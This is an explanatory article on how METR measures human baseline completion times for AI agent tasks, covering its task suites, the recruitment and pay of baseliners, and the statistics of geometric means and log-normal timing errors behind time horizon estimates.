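# How human baseline completion times are measured for AI agent tasks

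## What a human baseline time is and how it is used

A human baseline time is how long a skilled person takes to finish a task that evaluators also give to an AI agent. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions, such as running commands and editing files, until it submits an answer. Evaluators use the human time to measure difficulty, so a task that takes a competent programmer four hours counts as harder than one that takes ten minutes. The main user of the method is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit whose widely reproduced chart of AI progress has human time on its vertical axis.

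A *baseliner* is a skilled person who attempts a task under recorded conditions so that an evaluator can measure the time. A *baseline* is one timed attempt by one baseliner, successful or not. The *task length* is the single human time that the evaluator assigns to the task. METR usually uses the geometric mean of the successful baselines (an average that multiplies times together instead of adding them). An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

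### Why measure difficulty in human time

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, criticizes this approach for several reasons. Models now reach top scores on each new benchmark faster than on the last, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Benchmark builders also often keep only the problems that current models get wrong, which biases comparisons with people. Human completion time, by contrast, can be used to compare weak and strong models on one scale, and most people already know roughly what an hour of work is.

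METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives a reason to measure tasks by their length. Agents often seem to fail because they cannot string together a long sequence of actions, and less often because they lack the skill for any one step. If that is right, a task's length is close to what makes it hard for them.

Organizations other than METR now use the unit too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though the human times were estimated rather than measured.

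The approach is related to item-response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's main idea as tying this kind of ability score to an outside scale. The research group Epoch AI uses no outside scale in its Capabilities Index. This lets it combine many benchmarks into one number, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

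Human time is useful here only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, and on the whole they are. Kwa and colleagues plotted their models' average success rate against the logarithm of human time and got a falling line that accounts for about four fifths of the variation (an R² of about 0.8). Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 human minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. By their estimate, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for an agent than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

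### Three times that are easy to confuse

The "two hours" in a two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, and the time the agent spends is not used in the calculation. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look up less and often write a program in one go. METR does not publish exact figures for agents' speed because it depends heavily on which company serves the model and how the evaluator has set up the agent.

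The horizon is calculated from how long tasks take people, not how long agents spend on them, so it also isn't a limit on how long an agent can work unattended. An agent might run all night on a problem that a person would solve in ten minutes, and still get it wrong. Another might finish in forty minutes a task that takes a person a working day.

A long task, in METR's sense, is one that people cannot easily split up, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes the next fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

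In practice, a 50% success rate at a given task length reflects a mixture of tasks the agent always solves, tasks it never solves, and tasks it solves only some of the time. METR examined how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest.

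### Where the tasks come from

METR's first task suite, which it now calls Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), dates from March 2025 and contains 170 tasks from three sources. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer program scores every task.

The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, a person picks the shell script from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", which takes about three seconds. METR wrote these tasks because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer, and a scale starting at several minutes could not have distinguished between them.

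HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks and covers most of the range, from 1 minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the baseliner or agent receives example files in two data formats, works out the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a Python script to do it. Many HCAST tasks give a score instead of a pass or fail. For these, METR sets a target score in advance, tells the baseliner to reach it, and judges the agent by the same target.

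The remaining 7 tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning. One task is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible while producing the same result. This work has no clear end point, since a script can usually be made a little faster. METR therefore sets the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The "8 hours" on a RE-Bench task is thus a time allowance, whereas the time on an HCAST task is how long people took to reach a fixed score.

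In January 2026 METR replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The human time changed for 26 of the revised tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. Under the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR attributed such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to random noise in the runs.

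### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR runs each agent several times on every task (about eight in the 2025 paper, six more recently) and records each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve for each agent, with this formula:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the probability that the agent succeeds in one run at a given task, t is the length of that task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is one half, the agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. Shorter tasks make the value inside σ positive and raise the probability above 50%, and longer tasks make it negative and lower the probability below 50%. The base of the logarithm only changes the size of β. With base 2, each doubling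 of the task length lowers the value inside σ by β.

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 runs at each of four tasks, which take 15, 30, 120 and 240 minutes, and succeeds 77, 65, 35 and 23 times. The best-fitting curve has a β of about 0.6 and crosses 50% at 60 minutes, so the agent's time horizon is one hour. None of the tasks takes an hour; the horizon is a point on the curve between the 30-minute and 120-minute tasks. The same curve crosses 80% at about 12 minutes, which is the agent's 80% horizon. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a realistic gap given that Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

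The fitting procedure adjusts h and β, but not t, until the curve matches the agent's record as closely as possible. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, that METR treats the human time for each task as precisely known, even when it comes from very few attempts or a guess. Any error in t therefore carries over into the fitted curve. The table shows what happens to the invented agent if its recorded task lengths are wrong.

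| Successes in 100 runs | Recorded task length | True length if every time is 1.5 times too long | True length if only the two longest times are double what they should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 15 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| 65 | 30 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| 35 | 120 min | 80 min | 60 min |
| 23 | 240 min | 160 min | 120 min |
| **50% horizon** | **60 min** | **40 min** | **42 min** |
| **80% horizon** | **12 min** | **8 min** | **14 min** |

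An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies the horizon by that factor, because only the difference between log h and log t matters. An error confined to the long tasks bends the curve. Here it lowers the 50% horizon by almost a third and raises the 80% horizon slightly, even though the agent's record is identical in all three cases.

METR's published error bars only partly account for errors in the human times. Kwa and colleagues calculated them by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and agent runs 10,000 times and refitting the curve each time. Resampling the tasks captures some of the scatter from random timing errors, but the procedure doesn't resample the human attempts behind each t. And if all the human times are too long by the same proportion, the intervals shift with the horizons and look as tight as before.

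### Where the measurement stands

The best-performing model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. By early 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reported that estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), wrote that she did not take the specific number literally.

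One would expect an interval that wide from the formula. Locating the point where an agent succeeds half the time requires a good number of tasks that the agent fails, and TH1.1 has few that the strongest models still fail. As a result, small decisions in the analysis start to affect the estimate. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

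That warning concerns TH1.1. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Longer tasks can extend the range of time horizons the chart can measure, but each needs a value of t, and timing even one person on a task that takes weeks is expensive.

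Even for ordinary tasks, there is little human data. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts per task in TH1.1 at about four, and report that 29% of tasks use an expert's value instead of a measured time. With so few attempts, a baseline time depends a good deal on who makes them and under what conditions, which attempts the evaluator counts, and how the evaluator combines their times.

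## Timed attempts: recruiting, paying and recording baseliners

METR gets most of its human times by hiring contractors and timing them on its tasks. The procedure differs between its three sources of tasks, and HCAST's matters most because HCAST supplies nearly every task longer than half a minute. An HCAST baseliner does the same task as the agent, in the same computing environment, while METR records the session.

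### Finding people and matching them to tasks

David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on HCAST, told Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR wants times from people one would naturally expect to do the tasks. He said timing random people off the street would not be very useful, since they don't do this kind of work. METR therefore recruits professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that these recruits have about five years of relevant experience on average, with software engineers having more than the other two groups, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

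METR does not require formal credentials, though. In *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice for remote part-time work, METR asks applicants to do a sample task, which it expects to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours. It pays them for the time and judges them on the result. The notice is undated, but in it METR mentions its evaluation of o1-preview and asks for at least 16 hours of work before the end of January, so it probably dates from the months before METR published its first time horizons in March 2025.

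METR then assigns people to tasks by hand, according to what they know. Rein told Filan that a baseliner sometimes turns out never to have used a tool the task depends on. Kwa and colleagues also write that their matching is unlikely to be perfect and that baseliners' skills vary significantly. If a badly matched baseliner fails, METR leaves the attempt out of the calculation, because it uses only successful times. If the baseliner succeeds, the task's length includes the hours spent learning the tool, which someone familiar with it would not have needed.

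### What METR pays

In the notice, METR offers $100 an hour, and possibly more to people with a lot of experience or skill. It adds two bonuses, both based on the average number of hours baseliners take to finish the task. Everyone who succeeds gets $50 times that average, and the fastest of them gets a further $100 times that average. The table shows the payments for an invented task that three people attempt, with an average time of four hours.

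| Baseliner | Hourly pay | Bonus for success | Bonus for fastest success | Total | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 3 hours | $300 | $200 | $400 | $900 | $300 |
| Succeeds in 5 hours | $500 | $200 | – | $700 | $140 |
| Fails after 4 hours | $400 | – | – | $400 | $100 |

An hourly wage on its own rewards people for taking longer. The bonus for the fastest success counters this, but only for people who have a chance of winning it. If the second baseliner in the table had finished an hour sooner, they would have earned about $120 less on this task and gained only an hour to spend on the next one. The scheme also gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks early, and this affects which attempts succeed.

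Under the notice, METR also splits the bonus evenly between the baseliners when nobody succeeds, and gives it to the person with the highest score when a task has a graded score instead of a pass or fail. The second rule is a little odd for HCAST, where METR gives baseliners a target score on graded tasks. If METR applied it there, baseliners had a reason to keep improving their work after reaching the target, and the recorded times would be too long. Kwa and colleagues mention only bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times, so it's unclear which rule METR used.

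They also give no dollar amounts, and METR had raised its pay shortly before it posted the notice, so at least some earlier baseliners earned less than the amounts in the table. They do report that METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. That limit makes it hard to time anything longer than a working day, although the longest HCAST tasks have recorded lengths of up to 30 hours.

### Working against the clock

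Baseliners on HCAST tasks work in Vivaria, an open-source platform that METR built for running AI agents. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and usually come with starter files such as code, data and documentation. Baseliners can do every task by typing commands and editing text, so they need no tools that the agents lack.

Baseliners may use the internet but not language models. If they could use a language model, their times would depend partly on the model's ability, and METR would be comparing AI with people who had AI help. Kwa and colleagues recorded baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and discarded attempts in which they found disallowed AI tools. They don't report how many attempts they discarded for this reason.

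Baseliners can take breaks whenever they like. METR doesn't count the breaks, but expects people to work swiftly the rest of the time. The recorded time is therefore closer to working time than to total elapsed time. It would miss any thinking a baseliner did during a break, which is more likely on a task spread over two days than on one that takes twenty minutes.

On tasks with a graded score, timing stops when the baseliner reaches the target score. Without a target, one baseliner might submit the first version that works while another spends the afternoon improving theirs, so their times would measure different amounts of work.

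The need to time people has influenced the tasks. Very few of them punish a single mistake, apart from submitting an answer too early. Kwa and colleagues say they avoided such tasks partly to reduce the expected cost of human baselines, since one slip near the end would waste hours of paid work. This makes the tasks somewhat less realistic, because a single mistake often matters more in real work.

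People and agents no longer work on quite the same platform. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January, it moved its agents from Vivaria to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The change seems to make little difference. METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems and found a statistically significant difference on only three tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored somewhat better overall on Vivaria, but the gap between o3's time horizons on the old tasks, 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, was well within the error bars of either figure.

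### How many attempts there are

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of these baselines, 558 were for HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of those succeeded. Another 249 were for SWAA tasks, and 236 of those succeeded. A SWAA attempt lasts only seconds, so practically all of the hours were spent on HCAST and RE-Bench, at an average of about four and a half hours per attempt.

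In an appendix on HCAST, the same authors count 286 successful baselines from approximately 460 attempts, and they describe all 286 as HCAST baselines. They do not explain the difference between 460 and 558. Neither pair of numbers gives a reliable success rate. The rate would be 51% with one total and 62% with the other, and the 460 seem to include attempts that METR set aside for reasons other than failure, such as the use of AI tools or the task not being in the final suite.

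These attempts cover 148 of 169 tasks (the paper elsewhere gives the total as 170). The other 21 are HCAST tasks whose lengths researchers estimated. If all 286 successes were on HCAST tasks, they are spread over about 76 tasks, an average of fewer than four per task.

METR had at least one person complete each task, including those 21, to confirm that the instructions made success possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, and Kwa and colleagues leave their attempts out of the counts, so a task that someone has completed can still have no baseline.

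At $100 an hour, 2,529 hours would cost about $250,000 before bonuses. Rein, speaking from memory, told Filan that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. The two figures are compatible because the 2,529 hours include RE-Bench and some people worked at the earlier rate. Rein thought creating the tasks cost more than the baselines. A main author of the paper, writing for METR (2026), says creating tasks and timing people were so expensive that the team did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result.

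At the base rate of $100 an hour, a single attempt at a 167-hour task, which Kwa and colleagues treat as a month of full-time work, would cost $16,700. Rein also pointed out that long tasks require more specialized people, who charge more, and that people fail them more often. Because of those failures, METR would have to pay for several attempts to get one usable time.

### Timing tasks that take seconds

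METR's usual set-up adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds to each recorded time. This overhead is negligible on an hour-long task, but ten seconds of it would turn the three-second SWAA question about which file is a shell script into a thirteen-second task.

METR therefore built a separate web app for SWAA and timed its own employees with it. The timer started after the employee had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose a response, so it covered only reading and answering the question. Three of the five task families ask for a decision, such as which file probably contains a password, which team at a company should look into an alert, or what action a request calls for. The other two ask for a missing word of code or the answer to an arithmetic problem. Employees got only one choice on decision tasks, to prevent guessing, but on the others they could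 keep trying until they got the answer right or gave up. METR timed each decision task four times and each of the other tasks three times.

The 95% success rate on SWAA is far higher than on the longer tasks, probably partly because of how METR selected the tasks. It wrote 71 and removed any that more than one baseliner failed, which left 66. The employees also knew the kind of work METR does, and at least one, Nikola Jurkovic, co-wrote the paper. A contractor seeing such questions for the first time might well be slower, though not by much on a question that takes two seconds.

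SWAA's recorded times exclude reading the general instructions. This suits very short tasks, but it means SWAA and HCAST times don't measure quite the same thing. The time for an HCAST task that takes a minute or two includes reading what to do and working out how to submit the answer. A person could do the same amount of thinking in both and get a noticeably longer time on HCAST.

According to METR's note, it makes little difference to the slope of the overall trend whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. An overhead of tens of seconds would have been well outside that range, so the special timer was worth building.

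### Fixing the time and measuring the score

For RE-Bench, whose tasks have no clear end point, METR fixed the time and measured how well people did. In one task, the baseliner receives a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) are in scrambled order, and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

The baseliners came from the same pool as HCAST's and worked under the same incentives, but METR told them to get the best score they could within eight hours. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold for agents at the average score of the baseliners who worked for about eight hours.

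If people's scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of those who worked for eight hours fell short of the threshold. A person would then have about an even chance of succeeding at an eight-hour RE-Bench task in that time, whereas an eight-hour HCAST task is one that took eight hours for the people who completed it. The HCAST time doesn't reflect how many others tried and failed.

METR let RE-Bench baseliners use AI tools, which it forbade on HCAST. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores. If so, an agent has to match what a person achieved with AI help, which makes the task harder to pass than if the person had worked eight hours unaided. This probably lowers the measured horizons of the strongest agents, since weaker agents rarely pass these tasks anyway. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 40% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.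 Kwa and colleagues don't estimate how much the tools helped, but the effect on any horizon is probably modest because TH1.0 includes only seven RE-Bench tasks.

### What people spend the time on

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and noted how people spent their time. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer correctly. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port or machine to another).

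The first finding makes short times hard to interpret. If a task has a recorded time of ten minutes, the actual problem might have taken anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes, so two tasks with the same recorded time can differ threefold in the work they require. The overhead is roughly fixed, so it matters much less on long tasks. Five minutes of reading is half of a ten-minute task but only about 1% of an eight-hour one.

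This could help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human completion time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. If a 15-minute task takes longer than a 5-minute one mainly because its instructions take longer to read and understand, there is little reason to expect it to be harder for agents. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could use the existing recordings to subtract the reading time from each short baseline, then check whether the remaining time better predicts agents' success.

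The time people spend recalling information is a different problem, because Kwa and colleagues do not report that it is limited to short tasks. Professionals also look things up in their ordinary work, so this time belongs in a measure of how long a task takes a person. But agents need to look up fewer things, and doing so is mostly not what makes a task hard for them. If recall took exactly a quarter of the time on every task, every task would take a third longer than it would for someone who remembered everything, and by the time horizon formula, every horizon would be a third longer too. But the share surely varies between tasks, so some tasks have long recorded times without being correspondingly hard for an agent.

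Kwa and colleagues also report that changing one task made it slower for people but easier for an agent. The original task was to find a fact in a collection of local research papers. They changed the folder names to random numbers and the file names to meaningless ones like "final", and they stopped telling the baseliner or agent which report to look in. Baseliners' time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the file name was "ARA report", and guessed. Without that hint, it searched more broadly and found the answer more often.

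This is one task and one model, so it can't show how often human time and difficulty for agents move in opposite directions. It does show that careful timing wouldn't prevent this, because someone relying only on the two human times would predict the wrong effect on o1 even if both times were accurate.

### Time and expertise

The recordings, common environment and target score help make the HCAST procedure well suited to measuring how long a qualified person needs, without AI help, to complete a self-contained task to a fixed standard. The procedure is much less suited to measuring how hard it is to become qualified.

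Filan raised this objection with Rein, using an example. Most adults can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand in perhaps a couple of minutes. Far fewer can solve a separable differential equation (common in introductory calculus), but those who can may also need only a couple of minutes. Measured by completion time, the two tasks are equally hard, although the second requires years more education. Choosing baseliners for their expertise could therefore produce similar times for tasks of very different difficulty.

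Rein agreed that the question was important, but he regards the effect as largely intended. Other benchmarks already measure whether AI can answer questions that few people can, and models do very well on them. His examples were International Mathematical Olympiad problems and GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions that he worked on. Yet models often fail at things most people find easy, like slightly complicated errands on a computer. METR wants to separate out the expertise a task requires and measure something closer to the number of actions it takes. It uses human time as a rough stand-in for that number, which it has found difficult to define and count directly. Rein was cautious about this approach and called it very much an open area.

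I think his argument works better for some tasks than for others.

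## Combining several times into one task length

People who complete the same task often take very different times, but METR's formula uses only one length per task. For HCAST and SWAA tasks, METR sets that length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

### How the geometric mean works

The geometric mean of n times is the n-th root of their product:

G = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

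Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 30, 60 and 240 minutes. The product of the times is 432,000 and its cube root is about 76, so the task length is about 76 minutes. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 110 minutes, and the median (the middle value) is 60.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the same formula becomes:

log G = (log t₁ + log t₂ + … + log tₙ) / n

Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to minutes therefore gives the geometric mean. The three times in the example are zero, one and three doublings above 30 minutes. The average is one and a third doublings, and 30 × 2^(4/3) is again about 76 minutes.

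The geometric mean works with ratios, so a person who takes twice as long as usual cancels out a person who takes half as long. It also limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If the slowest baseliner had needed 480 minutes instead of 240, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 110 to 190 minutes and the geometric mean from 76 to 95, while the median would have stayed at 60.

### Log-normal times and the median person

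Kwa and colleagues justify using the geometric mean by saying that baseline times are roughly log-normal, so it predicts AI models' success better than the arithmetic mean does.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution (a bell curve). Log-normal values are always positive and have a long upper tail, which is plausible for completion times. The distribution tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. For example, a baseliner might take 1.5 times as long as usual because they don't know a software library, and misreading the instructions might multiply that time by another 1.3. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities usually has a roughly normal distribution.

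Let μ be the average of the log times across everyone who could have been a baseliner and would have succeeded, and let σ be their standard deviation. (This σ is unrelated to the logistic function σ in the time horizon formula.) The bell curve of log times is symmetric, so half of these people have a log time below μ. Converting back to minutes keeps people in the same order from fastest to slowest, so half of them finish in less than e^μ, which makes e^μ the median time. The baseliners' average log time estimates μ, so the geometric mean of their times estimates e^μ.

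The median of the baseliners' times estimates the same quantity as their geometric mean, but less precisely. With three log-normal times, the variance of the median's logarithm is about 35% higher than that of the geometric mean's logarithm, because the median doesn't depend on how far away the other two times are.

An employer who pays by the hour cares about a different number. Someone who takes four times as long as the median person costs three extra median times, while someone who takes a quarter as long saves only three quarters of one. The average cost is therefore above the median cost. To find out by how much, write a person's time as e^y, where y is their log time, and average it over the bell curve. The bell curve contributes the exponent −(y − μ)²/2σ², and completing the square gives:

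y − (y − μ)²/2σ² = μ + σ²/2 − (y − μ − σ²)²/2σ²

The last term describes the same bell curve moved to the right by σ². The area under it is still one, so the average is exp(μ + σ²/2), and:

arithmetic mean / median = exp(σ²/2)

In the research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimates σ at 0.78 for individual baselines, which makes the mean time about 1.36 times the median. If the median time for a task is an hour, the mean is about 81 minutes, and an employer who had 100 people do the task would expect to pay for about 136 hours.

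### What arithmetic means would change

One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, estimated that using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise the averages by about 25%. Setting exp(σ²/2) equal to 1.25 gives a σ of 0.67, lower than METR's later estimate. But that formula gives the ratio of the true mean to the true median, which the two averages would match only if METR had timed an unlimited number of people. With few attempts the gap is smaller, and with one attempt both averages equal that person's time.

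The formula for small samples follows from the same argument. Dividing the arithmetic mean by the geometric mean gives the average of exp(yᵢ − ȳ), where yᵢ is one baseliner's log time and ȳ is the average log time of all n baseliners on the task. Each baseliner's own time pulls ȳ towards it, so the difference yᵢ − ȳ has a variance of σ²(1 − 1/n), a little less than σ². The expected ratio is therefore:

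exp(σ²(1 − 1/n)/2)

With a σ of 0.78, the arithmetic mean is on average 16% higher than the geometric mean for tasks with two successful baselines, 22% higher with three and 26% higher with four. The two METR figures are therefore compatible, and 0.67 is probably too low an estimate of how much baseliners differ.

This dependence on n is a good reason to avoid arithmetic means. If two tasks took the median person equally long, but one had a single success and the other had ten, an arithmetic mean would tend to make the second task look longer. The geometric mean doesn't have this problem on the logarithmic scale that the time horizon formula uses, because the expected average of the log times is μ however many times are averaged.

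The arithmetic mean is also noisier than the geometric mean, though only slightly in small samples. With a σ of 0.78, the variance of its logarithm is about 9% higher when there are two successes and about 38% higher when there are many. With the number of baselines METR has, the geometric mean should predict AI success only slightly better. Kwa and colleagues give no figures for the difference.

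Choosing an average of human times because it predicts AI success is also slightly awkward. If evaluators pick whichever average best matches the agents' results, the match isn't fully independent evidence that human time measures difficulty for AI. The difference between these two averages is too small for this to matter much, and log-normality is a sufficient reason on its own to prefer the geometric mean.

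### How precise one task length is

If the baselines are independent, the standard error of the average log time is σ/√n. With two successes and a σ of 0.67, the standard error is 0.47, which converts back to minutes as a factor, so a task length is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. With METR's estimate of 0.78 for σ, the factor is 1.7. For a task with a recorded length of one hour, the table uses METR's estimate to show the range that would contain the median person's time in 95% of cases.

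| Successful baselines | Typical error (one standard error) | 95% range for a recorded length of 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.2 | 13 to 277 minutes |
| 2 | factor of 1.7 | 20 to 177 minutes |
| 3 | factor of 1.6 | 25 to 145 minutes |
| 4 | factor of 1.5 | 28 to 129 minutes |
| 10 | factor of 1.3 | 37 to 97 minutes |

Most tasks belong in the upper rows. Nguyen and Fithian's figure of about four attempts per task includes failures, and roughly half of the attempts on longer tasks fail. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, gives two or three as the typical number of successful baselines per HCAST task. In a reply below it, someone apparently from METR describes the data as "often 0-2 baselines per task". Kwa and colleagues' totals imply a higher average of almost four successes per HCAST task, perhaps because a few tasks have many.

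Precision improves slowly with more attempts. METR would need about 15 successful attempts to be 95% confident that a task's estimated length is within a factor of 1.5 of the median person's time. If half of all attempts fail, METR would have to time 30 people on one task. At the average of four and a half hours per attempt and the base rate of $100 an hour, this would cost about $13,500 before bonuses. The same money would pay for three or four attempts at each of eight or nine tasks, which is probably more useful for estimating a time horizon because random errors in different tasks partly cancel.

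These ranges also depend on σ, which can't be estimated reliably from a single task. In the example, using only the times of 30, 60 and 240 minutes would give a 95% range from about 5 minutes to 17 hours. METR instead assumes that σ is the same for every task and estimates it from all the tasks with more than one success. With the shared value of 0.78, the range is 31 minutes to about 3 hours. If baseliners' times vary more on some tasks than on others, the shared value makes the lengths of the more variable tasks look more precise than they are.

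More attempts reduce only the random part of the error. If all the baseliners are slower than the people METR wants to measure, averaging ten of their times still gives an estimate that is too high.

### Are baseline times really log-normal?

METR tested the assumption in the note where it estimated σ. It modelled each successful time as the task's true length multiplied by log-normal noise, and compared each time with the geometric mean for its task. It reports that the model fits reasonably well, with passable quantile-quantile plots, which compare the sorted data with the values a normal distribution would produce and show a straight line when the match is good. METR also saw no clear sign that the spread varied systematically. It estimates that 80% of individual baselines are within about a factor of three of the task's true length.

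METR notes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that data for both task suites are in its public repository. An unreviewed reanalysis of the individual runs in that repository, posted as a forum comment, finds a worse fit to a log-normal distribution. It reports a skewness of 1.09 and an excess kurtosis of 8.2 for the log times after subtracting each task's typical log time. Both would be zero for a normal distribution. The positive skewness means that unusually slow attempts lie further from the typical time than unusually fast ones, even on a logarithmic scale. The high kurtosis means that extreme times are more common than a log-normal distribution predicts.

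The comment also compares three distributions by how well each predicts baselines left out of the fit. Modelling the log times with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails, scores about 67 points better than the log-normal. The log-normal scores about 54 points better than the Weibull, a common choice for modelling how long things take. The logarithm of a Weibull variable always has a longer tail on the fast side, but the comment finds a longer tail on the slow side. The Student-t doesn't fit perfectly either, because it is symmetric and the log times apparently aren't.

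These results don't necessarily contradict METR's. "Passable" is a modest claim, and a plot can look acceptable even when a few points at the ends are far off. The heavy tails might also come from combining tasks. If times vary little on routine tasks and a lot on tasks that depend on finding one trick, the combined data will have heavy tails even if the times on each task are log-normal. METR saw no clear sign of unequal spread, but it's hard to detect with two or three completion times per task. Skewness is also hard to measure, and can't be measured at all on a task with only two successes, because two times are always equally far from their midpoint.

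Even if the comment is right, the geometric mean is a better choice than the arithmetic mean. A Student-t distribution of log times has such heavy tails that the arithmetic mean of the times is infinite. Real attempts have limited length, so their actual mean is finite, but it would depend heavily on a few very slow attempts. The formula exp(σ²/2) would no longer give the ratio between the two means, and the ranges in the table would be less reliable. With positive skewness, the geometric mean would also be somewhat longer than the median person's time, as in the example, where the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the median is 60. The sample median would then be a reasonable alternative for tasks with many successes, although few tasks have enough for it to be stable.

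### When the choice of average matters

The choice between these averages has little effect on the trend in time horizons. Raising every task length by 25% would raise every model's horizon by 25% and leave the doubling time unchanged. Kwa and colleagues also tested more extreme choices by keeping only tasks with at least two baselines and running the analysis once with the fastest time for each task and once with the slowest. With a σ of 0.78, the slowest of two successful baseliners typically takes 2.4 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of four takes about five times as long. Kwa and colleagues describe their results as largely robust to these and other changes, though they ran the checks on a slightly different version of their data.

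For a single model, a 25% increase in task length is noticeable but smaller than the uncertainty METR reports. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lengthening every task by 25% would move the estimate to about 6 hours, well inside that interval. The actual change would probably be smaller, because using arithmetic means wouldn't change the lengths of RE-Bench tasks, which are fixed, or of tasks with only one successful baseline or an estimated length.

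The choice matters more when someone uses task lengths to calculate what human work would cost. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each of which takes the median person an hour. The geometric means add up to ten hours, but with a σ of 0.78 the expected total is 13.6 hours. Arithmetic means are the right ones to add because their sum equals the expected total. Neither average is much use for setting a deadline. A manager who wants a 90% chance of a given task being finished on time would need to allow about 2 hours 40 minutes for it.

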